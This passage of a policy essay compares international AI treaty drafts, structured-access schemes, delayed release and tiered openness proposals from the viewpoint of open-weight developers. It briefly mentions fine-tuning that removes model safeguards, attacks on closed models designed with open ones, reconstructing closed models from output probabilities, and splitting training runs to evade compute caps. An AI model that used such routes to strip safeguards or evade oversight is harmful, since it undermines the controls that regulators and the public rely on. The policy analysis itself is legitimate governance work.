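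These drawbacks resemble those that open-source developers see in a treaty, including the intrusion on individuals if the controls reached home computers. The argument about evasion also applies to chips. Gomes cites a warning that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. Those countries would then have a reason to buy uncontrolled ones. A rule about large training runs would also miss the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, because it takes little compute.

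### Can a coalition keep others from catching up?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team also relies on controlling chips, but to stop new training. It answers the objection that some countries would refuse to join by pointing to the chip supply chain. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States, China and their close allies refused to sell to an outside country, it could hardly build its own chips, and its existing ones would gradually wear out. Members would also check that outsiders weren't renting time on members' machines.

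Besides offering members computing power, the coalition would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. Its founders would start from a strong position. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

Smuggling is a weakness in this plan. At the price Scher and colleagues use, $160 million buys about 5,000 H100s, which could perform 10^24 operations in a little over two days. One undetected smuggling network of that size could supply enough chips to train a model at the MIRI draft's cap. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that enforcement will get harder the longer governments wait, because training methods and hardware will improve. But a hidden project would still be far smaller than today's largest data centres, so the reply is fairly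 convincing about future frontier models.

The argument is much less convincing for models that have already been trained. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says countries with few chips couldn't run existing high-end models at a competitive cost. This is true of the largest ones. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, well above the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. But an attacker doesn't need to compete on price, and $1,000 is cheap for a working attack on Firefox. Smaller models also improve quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

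Controlling chips can't take GLM-5.3 away from the people who have it. This gap in the reply is serious for someone who mainly fears cyberattacks, but it may be tolerable for someone who mainly fears superintelligence, provided that existing models can't contribute much to building it.

A release ban would also let closed developers keep training new models that somebody could steal or leak. A training cap would leave fewer new models to steal, but announcing it might bring some releases forward. The MIRI draft exempts existing models, so a developer would have good reason to finish and publish its next model before the cap took effect.

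## Can structured access replace published weights?

If a treaty stopped developers from publishing weights, researchers and security teams would need another way to study and use new models. The usual proposal is structured access, which lets outsiders work with a model under set conditions without receiving its weights.

Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild it. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what, for instance by vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those rules by altering the model or making their own copy.

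Shevlane doubts that developers can get the same result as structured access by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT but withheld the code that produced its text, because its replies were often offensive. Some users couldn't do anything with it, while others found substitute code online and got the complete chatbot running.

### From a chat window to the weights

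With black-box access, a researcher sends text to a model and reads the reply. This is enough to look for dangerous answers and to test ways of getting past safeguards. Companies sometimes give trusted testers more, such as the model's full written reasoning or a version without safety training. But nobody can try every prompt, so these tests can reveal faults but can't prove there are none.

Some services also report output probabilities, the odds the model gave to each possible next token, which help researchers study rare behaviour. A researcher who only reads replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in 10,000. If the service scores any text the researcher supplies, one query can show how likely that exact answer is. The probabilities don't explain why the model favours an answer, and they leak information about the model's design.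 *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who used such outputs to reconstruct details of closed models.

A fine-tuning service lets a researcher upload examples, and the company trains a separate copy of the model on them. This can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden. But the researcher can't see which weights changed and usually can't choose the training method. The company can also reject the examples. Shevlane wanted developers to vet modifications on safety grounds. That vetting would block most tests of what a hostile user could do, unless the developer made an exception.

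Reading activations remotely comes closer to having the weights. Northeastern University offers this through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large models on a supercomputer in Illinois. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau, 2024) describes how a researcher writes a program specifying which activations to record or change. The host carries out these steps while the model runs and returns the results. Many people can share one loaded copy, and nobody has to download a terabyte of weights. But researchers can't continue their work if the host removes the model, and NDIF hosts only open models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude give only black-box access.

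A company offering the same service for a closed model would have to screen the results. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that some combinations of weights and activations might let a user reconstruct the model. One solution is to give researchers a mock model for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real one.

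Researchers working directly on the weights in a secure facility could write their own training methods, examine any part of the model, and calculate which changes to a prompt would make it fail. They couldn't take a copy of the weights with them, and another team would need access to the same facility to repeat the work. Casper and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

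Structured access can also offer things that a download rarely includes, such as the training data, versions of the model saved during training, and the developer's own test results.

### Do existing schemes go deep enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With text alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. If the model's activations held no trace of whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the model didn't do this. Casper and colleagues also noted that researchers had designed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to open models, then tried them on the closed ones. A release ban would gradually leave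 auditors without up-to-date open models for this work.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum an auditor needs. These tests examine the actual system and work regardless of its design. A regulator checking whether a hiring tool discriminates may need little more, but black-box tests don't help a researcher who wants to know whether a model has an ability that the tests don't reveal.

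Progress since then has been slow. The EU's voluntary code calls for "appropriate" access and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that developers still decided what access outsiders got, and that access to a model's internals was highly limited.

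In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, backed a letter setting conditions for the arrangement (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). OpenAI also promised to let outside groups assess its models during training, but named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). By November OpenAI had a pilot programme, which Huo's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

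Many more people have access of a more limited kind. OpenAI's free programme for academics was to start with 10,000 participants in the summer of 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*). In August Anthropic opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists, and it offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. These programmes help scientists use a model in their work, but a free subscription doesn't let them examine the model's internals.

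Public computing schemes are smaller. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. In May 2026 Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago began offering researchers a range of models on its own supercomputers (Collins 2026, *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*).

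Winning a place in an access programme doesn't guarantee that a scientist can use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten such programmes, six of them from AI companies. Five accepted only certain kinds of institution, six didn't state how long access would last, and seven didn't report whether recipients used it. Lavinda also won a 25-seat workspace and asked the university for permission to use it with students. The university issued an automated ticket but hadn't given a substantive answer after 18 days, or by the time the paper appeared. This is a single case involving the author, but it shows how a company could count a laboratory as served before any research had begun.

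### The open-source reply

Open-source developers can reply that such access lasts only as long as someone else allows it. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) lets the company decide eligibility "in its sole discretion" and excludes for-profit firms. Anthropic can close the offer at any time, although scientists already enrolled generally keep their price for twelve months. Biologists and chemists get only its weaker Opus models, except for the first few participants in a programme that Anthropic is setting up with the American government.

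Governments can also decide who gets access. In July, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a worldwide ban on releasing weights, a researcher whom the US government refused access couldn't download a comparable new model from China instead.

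Under structured access, a team that wants to prove a company's safeguards don't work has to run its tests on the company's own machines, where the company may see the work. Charnock and colleagues recommend non-disclosure agreements to protect trade secrets, but a broadly worded agreement could also keep an embarrassing result from the public.

Privacy matters more than publication to a hospital or a dissident. Commey lists exposing prompts to the provider as one of the drawbacks of controlled access. Shevlane thinks companies can monitor use while respecting privacy, and better hardware may help. But to catch misuse, a company must learn something about what its users are doing. A hospital might accept a contract that limits what the company learns, but a dissident would have little reason to trust one.

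A business or a state would also still depend on its supplier, whose terms commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to train a competing model.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint about power, arguing that publishing weights lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. The public could have that say if a government or an independent body set the conditions of access. Shevlane is right that wide distribution isn't the same as democratic control. But the rules in force in 2026 came mostly from companies and one government, so users had no say in how others used a model and also lacked the freedom that published weights would have given them.

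### Taking the decision away from developers

A legal right to access would be more reliable than an invitation. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers such a right to data from the largest online platforms. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The platform must then provide the data or propose an alternative. Researchers promise to publish their results free of charge, so the platform can't require them to keep the results secret. Companies may still resist. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

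Independent researchers have no equivalent right to examine the internals of a closed AI model. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access, but only for its own evaluations. A treaty could require every member to create such a right and extend it to researchers from the other members. This would matter most in countries without a frontier developer.

Shevlane also suggested a neutral host for many developers' models, a "GitHub for structured access", where experts would decide what each user could do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* likewise proposes that independent bodies set the conditions of access. NDIF and Argonne show that public institutions can run the hardware. But a host needs the weights, so a release ban would leave NDIF with ageing models unless developers had to deposit new ones. Developers would worry that deposited weights might be stolen. NDIF's computing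 is also reserved for people with an American affiliation or collaborator, so a treaty would need hosts in several countries.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes protection for researchers who test models in good faith, even when their tests break a company's usage policy. Universities or other trusted third parties would approve researchers, who could appeal if a company suspended them. This would make it harder for a company to exclude its critics, but it wouldn't give researchers deeper access than the service already offers.

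### Releasing the weights later

Delayed release would eventually give people the weights themselves. OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. In August 2025, xAI published Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. A treaty could let developers publish any model a year after completing it. If open developers remained about three months behind closed developers, their published models would be about 15 months behind.

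The wait protects people only if defenders use it. Commey models a policy in which selected defenders get the model early. Their head start is useful only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and release comes after τ years, Commey's assumptions imply that the chance of this is:

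P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's baseline rate for attackers, 0.95 a year, which is illustrative.

| Delay before release | Defenders need 3 months on average | Defenders need 6 months | Defenders need 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 35% | 20% |
| 6 months | 74% | 52% | 32% |
| 1 year | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| 2 years | 81% | 68% | 50% |

Waiting longer than a year adds little, because attackers have often found another route by then. If a treaty halved the attackers' rate, a one-year delay would give defenders who needed six months a 74% chance, up from 64%.

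Delaying release works better against hacking than against biological threats, because biological defences take much longer to build and a model that helps someone make a virus remains dangerous after better models overtake it. The rule would therefore need an exception for particular abilities. Özcan and colleagues would allow openness in proportion to demonstrated safety, so the developer would have to make the case for release. A treaty could instead allow release at the end of the delay unless officials showed a specific danger. Open-source developers would surely prefer that, and courts that treat weights as speech probably would too.

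### Which objections can structured access meet?

Structured access could answer much of the objection about safety research if it included access to activations and unrestricted fine-tuning. It could also let others repeat experiments if hosts kept retired models running. Researchers might learn more than they do now, since companies reveal little about their closed models. But the record of voluntary schemes suggests that a treaty would have to require this access.

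Security teams could do much of their work through a service, as Project Glasswing showed, if they had access and were willing to share their code. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to defensive security work, but even its trusted users must follow its usage policies. Hobbyists would probably still not get access.

Structured access doesn't let people run a model privately on their own machines, and a company or government can still cut off their access. It also does little for competition, because the developer is still the only seller of access to its model. Delayed release would restore these benefits for older models, though a start-up competing on quality might find a 15-month-old model of little use. The speech objection would be weaker but wouldn't disappear.

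These gaps matter most under a release ban. Under a training cap, existing open models would stay nearly as capable as the best models, so people would need structured access mainly to study closed ones.

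## What exceptions do the draft treaties offer, and which objections do they answer?

None of the main treaty drafts makes an exception for open weights, but open-weight projects can qualify for the drafts' other exceptions. These cover small training runs, small groups of chips and some uses, such as medicine, and the MIRI draft also lets people keep the models they already have. Whether the exceptions answer an objection therefore depends mostly on how powerful a model the objection concerns.

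### What the MIRI draft leaves free

Article IV lets anyone train or fine-tune a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without telling an official. That is enough to train a model with one billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Scher and colleagues set the limit high enough that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. Developers can't stay under it by switching to less precise arithmetic, because Article II counts every operation, whatever its precision.

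Article V exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, so two servers with eight chips each would qualify, but three in one building would not. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they work on the same job over a network. Some open-source developers pool computers this way over the internet. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, an open model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. The draft would treat a similar project's machines as a covered cluster.

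The technical body "may authorize" exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. An exception could permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. The draft needs these exceptions because it defines AI very broadly. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad, and want to refine it so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers and image recognition.

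Article VIII gives research firmer protection. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, if the work doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Such work needs no prior approval, so a hospital team could invent a better way to read scans without asking, but would need approval to train a model above 10^22 FLOP with it. Officials would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or banned. The ban on publishing covers only banned research, so researchers could apparently still publish controlled work.

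These research rules are looser than those in the earlier draft on the book's website. *Article VIII* of that version doesn't mention application-specific research. It would restrict improvements in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI, and training methods designed for consumer hardware. Those methods would include QLoRA, a 2023 technique that let people fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single graphics card. The November text drops the reference to consumer hardware. It still restricts training methods that would greatly raise a general-purpose model's abilities or greatly cut the computation needed to develop one, methods that would let people develop superintelligence on scattered machines outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the training limits. Dropping consumer hardware is a real but partial concession to volunteers who make models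 run on home computers, because Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban would also need to cover better algorithms for running models.

The draft's most valuable exception for open-source users covers existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using weights that are already public. People could also write better prompts for those models and build software around them, because neither counts as training. The main restriction would be on large-scale further training.

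### The other treaty proposals

The 2023 treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil has much narrower exemptions. It exempts only models trained with less than 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a model with one billion weights on about 170 billion tokens. Anyone who develops or uses a model between that level and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow rules on, for example, information security and outside audits. The Dutch university's model from the earlier example would take fifty times as much compute as the lower threshold, so someone who downloaded it and ran it at home would also have to show compliance. The treaty doesn't mention open models. It has no exception for medicine or independent safety research, although it would have an international agency study powerful systems itself.

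PauseAI writes that its limit on models more powerful than GPT-4 "does not target narrow AI systems", such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Small general models could also be exempt from the requirement for approval before training, but PauseAI's example of a limit, one billion parameters, is below the size of most language models that people run at home. The proposal doesn't mention open models, but one of its supporting measures would make the creators of a model liable for crimes that people commit with it. This would be a heavy burden for open developers, because they can't reduce the risk by watching for criminals and cutting them off, as closed developers can. They might stop publishing their models even if the treaty allowed it.

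*A Narrow Path* relies on licensing, so an open developer's freedom would depend on the licence terms, which would probably be stricter for weights that a regulator couldn't recall.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty places no duties on developers whose models fall below its threshold. It has no provisions on open models or exceptions for particular uses, and Scholefield and colleagues, who proposed the treaty, write that "we do not propose exemptions for an international research institute". Several other proposals include such an exemption. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, for instance, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Open developers have good reason to prefer a treaty without this exemption, because exempting one laboratory would concentrate the most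 capable models in a single institution. Under the conditional treaty, a developer that passed the required audits could apparently publish its model's weights.

### Two schemes that grade releases

Two other proposals deal with release directly. Neither is a treaty, but a treaty could borrow from them.

Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on evidence of safety. National AI safety institutes would develop risk thresholds and testing methods with help from specialists in fields such as biology. Developers would use these to assess each model before release. Most models could remain fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it under security conditions like those UK Biobank sets for medical data. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, without receiving the weights. A developer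 that couldn't release a model safely would have to withhold it.

Özcan and colleagues give no training limits or test scores, so a developer couldn't yet use the scheme to decide about a particular model. Limiting downloads to approved researchers has also failed before. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models on those terms, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

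*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, sorts models into three tiers.

| | Tier 1: learning | Tier 2: exploration | Tier 3: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Education and training | Research and development | The most capable systems and riskiest uses, such as defence |
| Weights | Open | Open or restricted, depending on capability | No public download |
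| Users | Can stay anonymous | Register and accept terms as capability rises | Vetted organisations |
| Records of use | Not required | Kept | Full logs tied to a known user |

Officials would rate each model in four ways. For capability, they would look at training computation, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities, and give those tests the most weight in separating Tier 2 from Tier 3. For autonomy, they would use a scale from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. They would also consider how much harm a failure could do in the field where people use the model. The last rating combines the developer's declared purpose with evidence of safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

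T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Here T_C, T_A, T_D and T_S are the tiers indicated by capability, autonomy, domain and the combination of use and safety. A model that belongs in Tier 1 on three ratings and Tier 3 on the fourth goes into Tier 3. A second formula limits how widely people may share it:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X measures access to a model, from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone. B, the limit on X, never rises as capability, autonomy or potential harm increases, and never falls as evidence of safety improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability, above which, under the proposal, nobody should build or deploy a model. The formulas describe a principle more than a test, because Toh and Jain don't assign values to B or give a score at which Tier 3 begins.

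The scheme could be much stricter on open weights than the table suggests. Toh and Jain want officials to check whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. A model that fails gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. No safeguard yet reliably passes that test, so officials could move many open models from Tier 2 into Tier 3, where publication is forbidden. A cautious official would also rate the weights' autonomy by the most independent agent someone could build from them, because anyone who downloads a model can connect it to tools and let it work alone for hours.

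Toh and Jain propose that national safety institutes assign the tiers and that an international body publish common criteria. They compare that body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards but can't force anyone to adopt them, so a treaty would have to provide the enforcement.

### Four projects under the rules

A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion weights on 50 million tokens of private notes and fiction would use about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly one four-thousandth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. On a graphics card a tenth as fast as an H100, the job would take about seven hours, while reaching the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP would take more than three years. The hobbyist could train the model and post the result without asking anyone. The draft would probably cause difficulty only if the hobbyist invented a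 much better training method, which might be illegal to publish.

Özcan and colleagues' proposal would change little for this hobbyist, because they don't ask developers to withdraw existing models and most new small ones would probably stay open. Under Toh and Jain's proposal, a small model would probably fall in Tier 1 or the lower part of Tier 2, but the hobbyist could no longer build on a new Tier 3 model. Toh and Jain also point out that tests of the original model reveal little about modified versions, but they don't explain who would test the enormous number of versions that hobbyists post.

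The Dutch university's new model, at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, falls in the range where American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run. If the model were for medical use, the university could ask for an exception. The technical body would then start from a presumption of approval, but Article IV doesn't say whether the two inspectors would still have to sign off. If so, the university's biggest obstacle would remain. The university would also have to hand over the finished model if the technical body wanted to test it. After that, it could apparently publish the weights.

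Neither tiered scheme would send inspectors to the university. Özcan and colleagues would expect it to assess the risks before publishing. Under Toh and Jain's rules, the conditions would depend partly on the model's stated purpose. A model for teaching could qualify for Tier 1 and anonymous downloads, while the same model offered for research would start in Tier 2. That gives developers an incentive to describe research models as teaching aids, although officials would check the description against the model's abilities.

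The MIRI draft would forbid a regional laboratory from using 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train an existing open model further, because that is twice the draft's limit for further training. The run would cost about $370,000 at the rate DeepSeek reported, and would take a model with 70 billion weights through about 480 billion tokens. The laboratory could still ask permission to use the same amount of computation on a new model, such as one with 7 billion weights trained on 4.8 trillion tokens. Scher and colleagues set a lower limit for further training than for new models because many existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and large modifications could make them even more capable. The rule makes sense for that purpose, but it hurts developers who adapt other people's models because they can't afford to train their own.

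The laboratory might try to split the training into smaller runs, since the draft limits each run and has no clear rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Twenty-one runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would exceed the planned total, and 16 H100s could finish them in about five months without anyone registering the chips. Officials would surely call this evasion, and they could close this loophole by counting all further training of a model together. That would create a problem for open weights, because volunteers often build on one another's versions without knowing how much computation went into them.

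The tiered schemes do not separately limit further training. The laboratory could continue training the model, then publish the weights if the improved model passed its safety assessment or stayed in a tier that allows open weights.

The last developer plans a new open model at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek's R1. At DeepSeek's reported rate, the computing would cost about $7.5 million. The MIRI draft forbids this run, whether or not the developer means to publish the model, unless the technical body grants an exception. Article II would have officials assume that unauthorised training above the limits is intended to create superintelligence, even if the developer only wanted a better coding assistant. If the developer went ahead without an exception, its government would have to halt the run, and in an extreme case other countries could cite the run as grounds for sabotage or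 an attack.

An exception might not help an open developer much either. If the technical body allowed a model of this size for medical use, anyone could fine-tune published weights for something else, so officials would have good reason to require that the weights stay secret. A closed company could accept that condition and still sell the model to hospitals.

Under the tiered schemes, the developer could train the model unless it exceeded Toh and Jain's maximum capability. Özcan and colleagues would allow an open release if the evidence of safety were good enough. Toh and Jain would forbid it if the model reached Tier 3, which seems likely for a new model that can work as an agent for long periods, but OpenAI could train and sell the same model under supervision. For open developers, Toh and Jain's scheme would therefore work much like a ban on releasing frontier models. The MIRI draft would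 stop OpenAI as well.

### Which clauses answer which objections?

The table compares the objections with the provisions of four proposals. "Partly" means a provision reduces the problem but leaves a substantial part of it. "Not addressed" means no provision deals with the problem directly.

| Objection | MIRI draft | 2023 treaty | PauseAI | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed leaders keep their head start | Partly: Article IV caps their new models | Answered: Article II also bans use of existing models above the cap | Partly: new models above GPT-4 need a safety guarantee | Not addressed |
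| Rules burden small developers | Partly: Article IV exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP | Partly: Article II starts at 10^21 FLOP | Partly: small and narrow models exempt | Partly: duties start at a threshold |
| Power becomes concentrated | Partly: Article I bans superintelligence for all members | Partly: Article II covers armed forces | Partly: calls for democratic control | Partly: would ideally cover military models |
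| Safety researchers and cyber defenders lose models | Partly: Article IV allows exceptions for safety evaluations | Not addressed | Not addressed | Partly: public evaluators can look inside models |
| Science becomes less open | Partly: Article VIII permits application research | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Limits restrict speech | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
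| Enforcement reaches individuals | Partly: Article V exempts small clusters | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Some countries are left behind | Partly: Article VI favours chip sales between members | Partly: Article VII promises efforts to share benefits | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Nobody can hold the decision-makers to account | Partly: emergency changes lapse under Article III | Partly: members review the cap each year under Article III | Not addressed | Partly: national institutes decide |
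| Releases move elsewhere | Partly: Articles VI and XII restrict chips and allow enforcement against outsiders | Not addressed | Partly: all UN members would sign | Partly: needs the United States and China |

The proposals fully answer only one objection, the one about the leaders' head start. The 2023 treaty does so by banning existing models above its cap, so OpenAI could not keep selling one and nobody could keep a downloaded copy. The same ban would justify searching people's computers. The MIRI draft avoids those searches by letting everyone keep existing models, but this preserves part of the leaders' advantage. A single rule about existing models can't fully meet the objections to both the head start and the searches.

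The MIRI draft responds to more objections than the others, partly because it is much longer. It also aims to separate building new models from using old ones, so that most users are left alone. The 2023 treaty makes no such distinction. It would also take effect once any two countries had ratified it, so it could begin without China or the United States and leave developers there free to publish.

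The conditional treaty restricts training the least, but it does less to answer the objection about competition. A closed developer that passed its audits could keep building larger models. An open developer would have to convince the same auditors that its model would be safe even after other people removed the safeguards. Scholefield and colleagues don't set a separate standard for open models, but an auditor who considered malicious use could hardly ignore this added risk.

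None of the four draft treaties has a clause on free speech. The drafters may expect national courts to handle the free speech objection, since a treaty can't override the American Constitution. But they could reduce the conflict with free speech by exempting papers, source code and weights that researchers share to test a published claim. Article VIII of the MIRI draft protects research on particular applications, but the speech objection is strongest for research on AI in general.

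Exceptions based on purpose also suit closed products better than open weights. An official can approve a system for diagnosing cancer because its owner controls what it does. A published general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, and even if a model was trained for medicine, people can fine-tune it for something else. This explains why drafters who exempt medicine and cars haven't found an equally simple exception for open models. An exception based on size is easier to apply, since a small model stays fairly small whoever downloads it.

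### Can open-source developers rely on the exceptions?

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, which would give the technical body a reason to lower it. If it cut the 10^22 FLOP limit threefold each year to match the trend in efficiency, the exemption would end at about 4 × 10^19 FLOP after five years. A team could then further train a 70-billion-weight model on only about 100 million tokens without permission, down from 24 billion at the start. The hobbyist could still fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model on private notes, but regional projects would need the inspectors' permission.

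Scher and colleagues can reply that the research ban would slow improvement in methods. That would protect the exemption only if the ban worked, and the ban is one of the rules that open-source developers most dislike. A minimum that officials couldn't lower would give those developers more security.

Exceptions that depend on an official's judgement are even less reliable. Article IV doesn't specify how long they last, what an applicant must prove or whether officials must hear the developer before ending one. Under the earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, an exception would need a two-thirds vote of the agency's council, or ten of its 15 seats, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. Either system could work for a carmaker that trains a new model every year under supervision, but an open developer needs an exception that will last, because it can't take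 back weights it published while the exception was in force. For the same reason, officials may refuse an open developer an exception they would have granted to a closed company.

Strict advocates of open source also reject grading openness. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2025 article in which Nick Vidal of the Open Source Initiative argues that openness is binary. The initiative maintains the best-known definition of open source, and its definition of open-source AI requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A model that only credentialed researchers may download does not meet this definition, nor does a Tier 2 model whose licence forbids certain uses. It is fair to object to calling these models "open", but restricted access may still be worth having for a researcher who would otherwise get none.

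The most serious complaint is that allowing people to publish small models doesn't answer an objection about powerful ones. Toh and Jain argue that a small model provides most of what a student needs. That is probably true for an introductory course, but much less true for a safety researcher studying behaviour that appears only in capable models, or a hospital that needs a frontier model on its own machines. Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and say that broad access to Tier 2 would manage this problem without removing it.

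Supporters of limits would answer that the exceptions stop there on purpose, because the most powerful models are the ones they fear. No choice of threshold can settle that disagreement, but a drafter could narrow it by letting developers publish a model above the threshold if it passed tests set in advance. Özcan and colleagues' proposal comes closest to this, and the conditional treaty might allow it in practice. The MIRI draft has no such exception, because MIRI doesn't trust anyone to predict what a larger model will be able to do before somebody trains it.
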